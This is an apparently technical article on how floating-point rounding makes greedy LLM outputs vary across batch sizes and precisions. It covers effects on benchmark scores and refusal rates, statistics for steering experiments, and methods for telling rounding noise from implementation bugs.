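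Flips are rare at any one token. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, the same change of batch size flipped the top token at 320 of 32,640 positions in bf16, 45 in fp16 and none in fp32. In a separate fp16 test, all 62 flips occurred where the gap between the top two tokens was below 0.05, as it was at only 4% of positions. But at the bf16 rate of about 1% per token, a 100-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one flip if flips were independent. The real chance may be lower, because these positions came from Wikipedia text, and models tend to be more confident about text they generate themselves.

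### One prompt, 1,000 completions

Thinking Machines ran Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", so most of the 80 versions must have split off later. Both birthplaces are correct, so this first flip wouldn't change a grade, but in a longer answer there are more chances for rounding to cause a flip that would.

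### Accuracy and length in 12 set-ups

Yuan and colleagues tested how much rounding changes benchmark results. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated this in bf16, fp16 and fp32. The two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, could generate up to 32,768 tokens, and the other two up to 2,048.

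The largest differences were on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 set-ups:

| Model | Accuracy, bf16 (points) | Accuracy, fp16 (points) | Accuracy, fp32 (points) | Answer length, bf16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
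| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst set-ups must be larger than the paper's abstract suggests in describing these results as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. Twelve accuracies with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must span at least 17.5 points. Each problem is worth 3.33 points, so the best and worst set-ups differed by at least six problems out of 30.

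The small number of problems explains part of this. Let q be the share of set-ups in which the model solves a given problem. If rounding affects each problem independently, then for n problems

standard deviation of accuracy = √(sum of q(1 − q) over all problems) / n

Suppose a third of the problems are toss-ups (q = 0.5) and rounding never affects the others. With 30 problems the standard deviation is √2.5/30, or 5.3 points. With 500 problems it is 1.3 points, because changes in opposite directions cancel more completely.

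For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the measured value on MATH500 was 1.04 points, about a ninth of the AIME'24 figure. MATH500's larger number of problems accounts for a factor of about four of this difference. AIME'24 is also harder, so a larger share of its problems are probably close to toss-ups. Although the MATH500 score was stable, the texts of at least two of the 12 bf16 answers diverged for 99.6% of its problems.

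The standard deviation of 9.15 points is probably an overestimate. Even if each of the 30 problems had an independent 50% chance of being solved, the formula would give only 9.1 points. It is also the largest of 20 bf16 results (four models on five benchmarks), and a standard deviation estimated from 12 values has an error of about 21%. That error could also explain why fp16 appears less stable than bf16 for one model.

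### How often a grade or a refusal changes

The share of prompts whose result changes is more useful for planning a steering experiment than the spread in accuracy. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) measured this share for Qwen3-4B in bf16 with greedy decoding, on 3,380 questions from five benchmarks. Restarting vLLM changed 24.6% of the texts, 3.0% of the final answers and 1.4% of the grades. Sending the same questions in a different order changed 29.0%, 3.6% and 1.7%, respectively. vLLM forms its batches while running, so even a restart can group the questions differently.

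Reordering changed about 6% of the grades on MATH500, where answers could be up to 4,096 tokens long, but only about 0.4% on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested how batch size affects safety behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, changing the batch size changed 0.51% of the safety labels. Most of these changes came from the automatic scoring, which sometimes labelled a reworded refusal as compliance. A manual review of 63 candidate changes found that 17 were real, which lowers the rate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the rate under automatic scoring ranged from zero to 2.39%.

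This is the closest available evidence for refusal experiments, but only one person did the manual review, and the models were small. The models also ran in fp16, and bf16 would probably cause more changes.

Label changes in opposite directions partly cancel in a total. If rounding changes m labels and each is equally likely to change either way, the net change has a standard deviation of √m. For 100 prompts, the standard deviation is 1.4 labels if two labels change and 2.4 if six change, as for long mathematics answers.

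### Comparing 30 refusals with 34

Suppose that a model refuses 30 of 100 harmful requests without steering and 34 with it (the numbers are invented). The totals don't show how many individual answers changed. The full counts might be:

| | Refuses when steered | Complies when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses when unsteered | 24 | 6 |
| Complies when unsteered | 10 | 60 |

Sixteen answers changed, ten towards refusal and six away from it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Rane also uses. The four extra refusals are therefore very weak evidence that the vector increases refusals in general.

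The researcher can estimate how much rounding contributes by repeating both conditions at five batch sizes. Suppose the unsteered runs give 30, 32, 29, 31 and 30 refusals, and the steered runs give 34, 33, 35, 32 and 34. The averages are 30.4 and 33.6, a difference of 3.2. If the runs are independent, the standard error of this difference due to rounding is 0.7, so rounding alone is unlikely to explain it.

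Because every run uses the same 100 prompts, the repeats show that steering changes the number of refusals on those prompts, but not that it would do so on others. Establishing that requires more prompts. With 400 prompts and the proportions in the table, the split would be 40 to 24, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

Matching the batch shapes of the steered and unsteered runs helps less than it does in patching experiments. Steering changes the numbers in every later layer, so rounding differs between the runs even with identical kernels, and this can change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied. A vector with no systematic effect on behaviour would therefore still change some of the texts. The share of texts that change is a poor measure of a steering effect unless the researcher compares it with the share that changes between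 unsteered runs.

### Repeating the baseline

Rane's results show that one repeat is too few to measure the noise level. Across three restarts of the same configuration, the number of grades that differed between two runs ranged from 25 to 62. When Rane set the noise level using only the pair with the fewest differences, an automatic check rejected the third run, even though its configuration was the same. Rane recommends at least three baseline runs, including some with the questions in a different order.

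Rerunning an experiment with different batch sizes doesn't always give independent repeats. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced the same number of flips and the same spread of errors, probably because the library used the same order of addition for all three. Checking that the repeated texts differ takes little effort.

### Scoring fixed text

The researcher can avoid token flips by not generating any text. Instead, they choose a continuation in advance and compute its probability with and without steering:

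log P(text) = sum of log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

To study refusals, a researcher could compare the log-probabilities of "I can't help with that" and "Sure, here is". Suppose these are −1.2 and −0.9 without steering, and −0.9 and −1.3 with it. The first minus the second rises from −0.3 to 0.4, so steering doubles the odds of the refusal relative to the compliant opening (e^0.7 ≈ 2.0).

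Every run reads the same tokens, so rounding can change the score only slightly. The two openings differ from the first word, and the noise there is the same as for an ordinary logit difference. The later words of a stock phrase are usually close to certain, and Fu and colleagues found that rounding hardly changes probabilities near 1. Both conditions should process the whole text in one pass, because cached and recomputed attention can round differently.

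A few greedily chosen tokens are usually enough to tell whether a model is refusing. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) relies on this in its method for preserving refusals when a model samples at high temperature.

The main limitation is that the score measures only one wording. A steered model might refuse with "I'm sorry" or start with "Sure" and refuse later. Scoring several openings and reading some generated answers reduces the chance of missing such refusals. Scoring works well for multiple-choice answers, but it can't replace generation when the model has to reason before answering.

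### Sampling many completions

Another option is to generate several completions per prompt at a temperature above zero and compare the rates. Greedy decoding can turn a change in probability from 49% to 51% into a different answer on every run. With sampling, the same change affects about 2% of completions. Fu and colleagues point out that rounding still affects sampled text, but its effect on a rate is roughly proportional to the size of the rounding error.

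Yuan and colleagues measured how much accuracy on AIME'24 varied across set-ups. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in bf16, the standard deviation was 9.15 points with a single greedy run, 1.7 with 16 completions per problem sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and 0.37 with 64. With 64 completions, the standard deviation was larger in fp32 (0.74 points) than in bf16, so most of the remaining variation was probably sampling noise.

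One recommendation is to report the average accuracy and answer length with error bars. The drawback is the compute needed to generate every answer 16 or 64 times. The averages also describe the model at the chosen temperature, so they may not apply to a deployed system that uses greedy decoding.

### fp32 and batch-invariant kernels

In fp32, each of the four models had the same accuracy on AIME'24 in all 12 set-ups. But very long answers can still diverge in fp32. On the hardest programming problems Yuan and colleagues tested, 24% of one reasoning model's answers and 30% of the other's diverged, on average after several thousand tokens. LayerCast has the same limitation because it also calculates in fp32.

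Batch-invariant kernels removed all variation between repeated runs in the Feynman experiment and in the tests by Rane and Kadadekar. In Rane's experiment, restarting the program or reordering the questions changed none of the 3,380 texts. Generation was about 4% slower, though this was measured while other jobs were sharing the GPU. Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed in earlier tests, and 22 changed again with the standard kernels but none with batch-invariant kernels.

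For steering, this repeatability can be misleading, because bf16 rounding may still have determined which of two nearly tied tokens was chosen in the steered or unsteered text. The researcher would get 30 and 34 refusals on every rerun, even if a slightly different order of floating-point addition would have given 31 and 32.

### Reporting the variation instead of removing it

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against treating variation in a model's output as a fault. A language model defines a probability distribution over texts, so a single fixed answer per prompt hides most of its behaviour. They report that evaluations with one greedy answer underestimate safety risks, because rare harmful answers appear only when researchers sample many times and vary the prompts. They prefer stable output distributions and stable meaning to bitwise-identical outputs,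 but accept that bitwise identity is valuable for debugging and some scientific audits.

Their argument is a convincing case against relying on greedy decoding but a much weaker defence of rounding noise. Joshi and colleagues themselves want the variation to reflect "true model uncertainty rather than uncontrolled numeric noise", and repeated greedy runs don't sample from the model's distribution. In the Feynman experiment, for example, the greedy runs split 992 to eight between two birthplaces, a ratio that depends on how often the server used each batch shape. Rounding can normally flip a token only when two candidates are nearly tied, so sampling would probably have produced each birthplace in hundreds of the 1,000 completions.

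Deterministic arithmetic also works with sampling. With a fixed random seed and batch-invariant kernels, a researcher can draw 64 different completions and reproduce all of them later. Yuan and colleagues came close to this when they sampled from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in fp32 and found the same average accuracy on AIME'24 in every set-up.

Sampled rates measure the size of a steering effect more accurately than greedy decoding does. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses, and a vector raises the probability of refusal from 45% to 55% on every prompt. Under greedy decoding, the refusal rate would go from 0% to 100%. If another vector raised the probability from 10% to 40%, greedy decoding would show no change, although the effect is three times as large.

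## Telling rounding noise from a bug

Two runs that should agree can also differ because of a bug. The difference can be as small as one caused by rounding, so its size alone is often not enough to identify the cause. It helps to check how the difference changes in a more precise format and where in the model it first appears.

### The higher-precision test

Rounding differences shrink when both runs use a more precise format, roughly in proportion to the spacing between the numbers the format can represent. A bug such as a wrong constant or a missing step has about the same effect in every format.

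| Change of format in both runs | Rounding differences shrink by about |
|---|---|
| fp16 to fp32 | 8,192 times |
| bf16 to fp32 | 65,536 times |
| fp32 to fp64 | 537 million times |

The last row refers to the 64-bit format (fp64), which has 52 fraction bits. The TransformerLens documentation page *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends it as a quick check. If a difference shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude from fp32 to fp64, it was rounding, and if it stays the same size, it is a bug. The project's rules for AI coding agents, in *AGENTS.md*, prohibit calling a difference rounding noise without evidence.

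Suppose that one implementation of RMSNorm uses ε = 0.00001 and another uses 0.000001. If the mean of the squares is 0.01, the outputs differ by 0.045%. Suppose also that rounding alone makes the two vectors differ by 1% in bf16:

| Format | Rounding only | Rounding and the wrong ε |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 1% | 1% |
| fp32 | 0.000015% | 0.045% |
| fp64 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴% | 0.045% |

The bug is invisible in bf16. In fp32 it is 3,000 times larger than the rounding error, but a researcher who looked only at the fp32 figure might still dismiss it. The fp64 run shows that the difference no longer shrinks as precision increases.

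An fp64 copy of GPT-2 small takes about 1 GB of memory, and a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 64 GB. One short prompt is enough, so the run can use a CPU.

The test needs care when code converts numbers to a fixed format whatever the researcher requests, because part of an "fp64" run may still round in fp32. Rounding can cause large jumps, such as a token flip or a switch of experts, and these usually disappear in a more precise format instead of shrinking gradually. Overflow in fp16 disappears in fp32 too, but the NaNs make it easy to recognise.

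### Finding the first difference

The TransformerLens page is for people who write adapters, which, as Larson explains, map the parts of a Hugging Face model to the library's common names. The procedure works for any two implementations of a model:

1. Load both in fp32 with eager attention, and turn off weight processing and dropout (the random removal of activations during training). Fused attention can hide bugs, according to the page.
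2. Start with a one-token prompt, then try 5 to 10 tokens, then longer prompts.
3. Compare the embeddings. In each layer, compare the normalised input, the queries, keys and values, the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Finish with the last normalisation and the logits. The first place where they disagree locates the bug.
4. If the models agree only while weight processing is off, turn on its steps one at a time until the difference appears.
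5. If the remaining difference could be rounding, repeat the comparison in fp64.

TransformerLens reports that most adapter bugs appear even with a one-token prompt. But an error in the attention scores has no effect on such a prompt, because the only attention weight is always 1.

The pattern of differences often suggests the cause. These are some of the common ones the page lists:

| Symptom | Likely cause |
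|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values are close, but all the logits are wrong | Wrong settings for the rotary frequencies |
| Queries, keys and values match, but the attention output doesn't | Wrong number of key and value heads, or wrong division into heads |
| The embeddings already differ | A missing scaling step, as in Gemma and T5 |
| The residual stream is wrong by a constant factor | A missing offset in the final normalisation weights |
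| The logits are flat or extreme | A missing cap on the size of the logits |
| Normalised values differ very slightly | The wrong ε |

The page treats a logit difference of 0.0001 or more in fp32 as suspicious, and gives 0.01 as the noise floor in bf16. The bf16 figure is too strict for many models. For any logit above 2, neighbouring bf16 numbers are at least 0.0156 apart, so a single rounding step would exceed 0.01.

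### A threshold for each layer

A fixed limit also ignores the way rounding differences accumulate from layer to layer. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, measure a separate threshold for each component. They look for bugs in training programs that divide a model between many GPUs, by comparing them with a trusted program on one GPU. They can't simply raise the precision, because kernels such as FlashAttention only accept low-precision formats. Their method has four steps:

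1. Run the trusted program and save the output of every component.
2. Run it again with a random change to the input, about as large as one rounding error.
3. Calculate the relative difference between the two runs at each component, and use it to set that component's threshold.
4. Run the program under test on the original input, and flag the components that exceed their thresholds.

In models of up to 128 layers, rounding differences stayed within a small multiple of the format's machine epsilon, the relative size of one rounding error. Two bugs produced errors of around 100 times epsilon. In bf16, that is a relative difference of roughly 40–80%, depending on the definition of epsilon.

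One of these bugs selected the wrong embeddings. The error was largest in the first few layers and then shrank, because the correct layers that followed removed part of the difference, so comparing only the logits would have understated the bug. The training loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to deviate by 3%, while the layer comparison took 54 seconds to reveal the bug. The method detected 11 known bugs and three new ones.

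When many components exceed their thresholds, Jiang and colleagues overwrite the input of every component with the same values in both programs. A correct component then gives nearly the same output in both, and only the faulty component's outputs still differ. This is activation patching used for debugging, so a researcher can do it with the same hooks as in a patching experiment.

The mathematical argument for the thresholds assumes newly initialised weights, so researchers should measure the thresholds directly on any trained model they use. A bf16 threshold would also miss the wrong ε in the example above, which changes the output by only 0.045%. The higher-precision test is more sensitive, but the code must support it.

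### GPT-2 small on Apple's GPU backend

A TransformerLens user, pbalogh, in *MPS (Apple Silicon) backend produces silently incorrect model outputs*, reported in 2026 that GPT-2 small gave wrong answers on a Mac mini. MPS is PyTorch's backend for Apple GPUs. The script ran the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" on the CPU and on the GPU:

| | CPU | Apple GPU |
|---|---|---|
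| Probability of "Mary" | 67.7% | 0.00% |
| Probability of "John" | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| Logit difference | +3.362 | −0.994 |
| Most likely next token | "Mary" | "the" |

There was no warning or error message, and the user had run about 100 patching experiments before noticing.

Apple's backend doesn't support fp64, but it isn't needed to diagnose this case. The model ran in fp32, the library's default, and the two logit differences are 4.36 apart. That is more than 40,000 times TransformerLens's threshold for a suspicious difference. The CPU result is close to the published average of 3.55 for this task, so the GPU result is wrong.

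Repeating the run and applying null interventions would probably not have revealed the problem. Both compare the GPU with itself, and a calculation can be wrong in the same way every time. The normalised patching score can also hide the error, because it doesn't show whether the clean and corrupted logit differences are right. Testing one prompt with a known answer, or making one comparison with the CPU, would have been enough to detect the error.

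The report attributes the failure to PyTorch and mentions dozens of open PyTorch issues about silently wrong results on Apple GPUs, in operations including indexing and `torch.where`. It doesn't identify the operation that failed here. Comparing each layer's output with the CPU result would have narrowed down the possibilities.

The issue had no replies by 4 March 2026. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utils module*, the function that picks a device now chooses the Apple GPU only if the user sets `TRANSFORMERLENS_ALLOW_MPS=1` and has a sufficiently recent version of PyTorch. TransformerLens also now runs separate tests on Macs before each release. The minimum version suggests that the maintainers consider newer PyTorch versions safe, but neither page names the faulty operation or confirms a fix. The script in the report requests the GPU by name, so the stricter automatic selection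 wouldn't have protected this user.

### Generation with and without a key-value cache

During text generation, a model normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache and processes only the newest token. Without the cache, it processes the whole text again at every step. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but can round differently.

In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared fp16 generation with and without the cache. They ran LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B on 700 school mathematics problems with five random seeds, using greedy decoding and two kinds of sampling. They wrote their own generation loop, which produced up to 128 tokens and used the same seed for both methods.

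The two runs produced different text in all 31,500 pairs. The cached runs were more accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and decoding method. As a control, the authors ran 600 examples per model for 32 steps in both fp16 and fp32. No token changed in fp32, so they conclude that fp16 rounding is the only cause of the divergence.

The control does pass the higher-precision test. But its fp16 results are very different from those of the main experiment:

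| Mean KL divergence | Main experiment, fp16, greedy | Control, fp16 | Control, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.68 | 0.113 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Mistral-7B | 11.46 | 0.122 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.66 | 0.112 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The paper reports that fp32 reduces the divergence by more than eight orders of magnitude, but this figure compares the first column with the last. Within the control, fp32 reduces the divergence by a factor of about four million. The main experiment was longer, but its divergence was high throughout its 128 steps, so length doesn't explain the gap between the two fp16 columns.

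The token flips in the fp16 control don't match the main experiment either. In the control, 1.0–1.2% of tokens changed. The paper doesn't define this rate, but it is probably a share of the 19,200 steps, because 1.15% of 600 examples isn't a whole number. If so, at most 221 of LLaMA-2's 600 examples contained a changed token. In the main experiment, every pair diverged, at least half of them at the first generated token.

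Several other results are far too large for fp16 rounding:

- The cosine similarity between the cached and uncached activations of Mistral fell to 0.015 in the first layer. For vectors of equal length, this means a difference 1.4 times as long as the vectors themselves. When Khatri changed the batch size in fp16, the difference was at most 0.17%, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.999999.
- Chodavarapu and Xu themselves measured an average fp16 accumulation error of only 0.036%.
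- A mean KL divergence of 10.68 is higher than a uniform guess over LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens could give, which is at most ln 32,000 = 10.4. (This assumes natural logarithms, PyTorch's default.)
- Yang, Tang and colleagues also compared cached and uncached runs, on different text, and found a KL divergence of 0.000018 in fp16.

More likely, the main experiment compared different text or misaligned positions. A large divergence is normal after a token flip, and the control fits this. If the divergence were about 10 wherever the tokens differed and almost zero elsewhere, LLaMA-2's average would be 0.0115 × 10 = 0.115, close to the reported 0.113.

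Misaligned positions could explain why so many runs diverged at the first token. The model returns activations for every token without a cache, but only for the newest token with one. Code that takes the first entry in both cases would compare the first token of the prompt with the newest token. Different text can't explain the divergence, because the paper states that both methods give identical activations for the prompt, so the first prediction should be identical too.

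That mistake might also explain why the difference between the activations grew 105-fold in LLaMA-2 and 35-fold in Mistral within a single layer. The first token usually acquires its massive activations in the early layers. The paper instead attributes the growth to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, so one rounding error affects them all. But LLaMA-2-7B doesn't share keys and values across heads, and the difference grew more in it than in Mistral.

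All of this is inferred from the published numbers. The paper doesn't link to its code, and no reply seems to have tested the explanation. Running the main experiment's code in fp32 would settle the question, because misaligned positions would cause the same divergence in any format.

The paper also uses activation patching to locate the divergence. At the first generation step, it copies the residual stream from the cached run into the uncached run, one layer at a time and then in all layers at once, and measures how much of the KL divergence this removes. The median for single layers was −0.019%, and patching all layers increased the divergence by 2.6–5.3%. The paper concludes that the error must be in the cache, not the residual stream, but acknowledges that this is an argument by elimination and that the cache itself has not been patched.

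The failed patch is weak evidence for that conclusion. Copying the residual stream after the last layer, at the right position, should reproduce the cached logits exactly at that step. But if the measurement covers all 32 steps, matching one of them perfectly removes only about 3% of the total difference. An uncached run also recomputes everything at the next step, so the patch can affect later steps only through the token it produces. A result near zero could therefore mean the patch was too brief to matter, or that the code applied it at the wrong position.

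Caching changes rounding, but the effect is small in simpler tests. In the forum thread *Model.generate use_cache=True generates different results than use_cache=False*, a user found that bf16 scores with and without the cache differed starting at the second generated token, while the printed fp32 scores agreed to within 0.0001. Steering experiments that generate text should still use the cache in both the steered and unsteered runs, or in neither.
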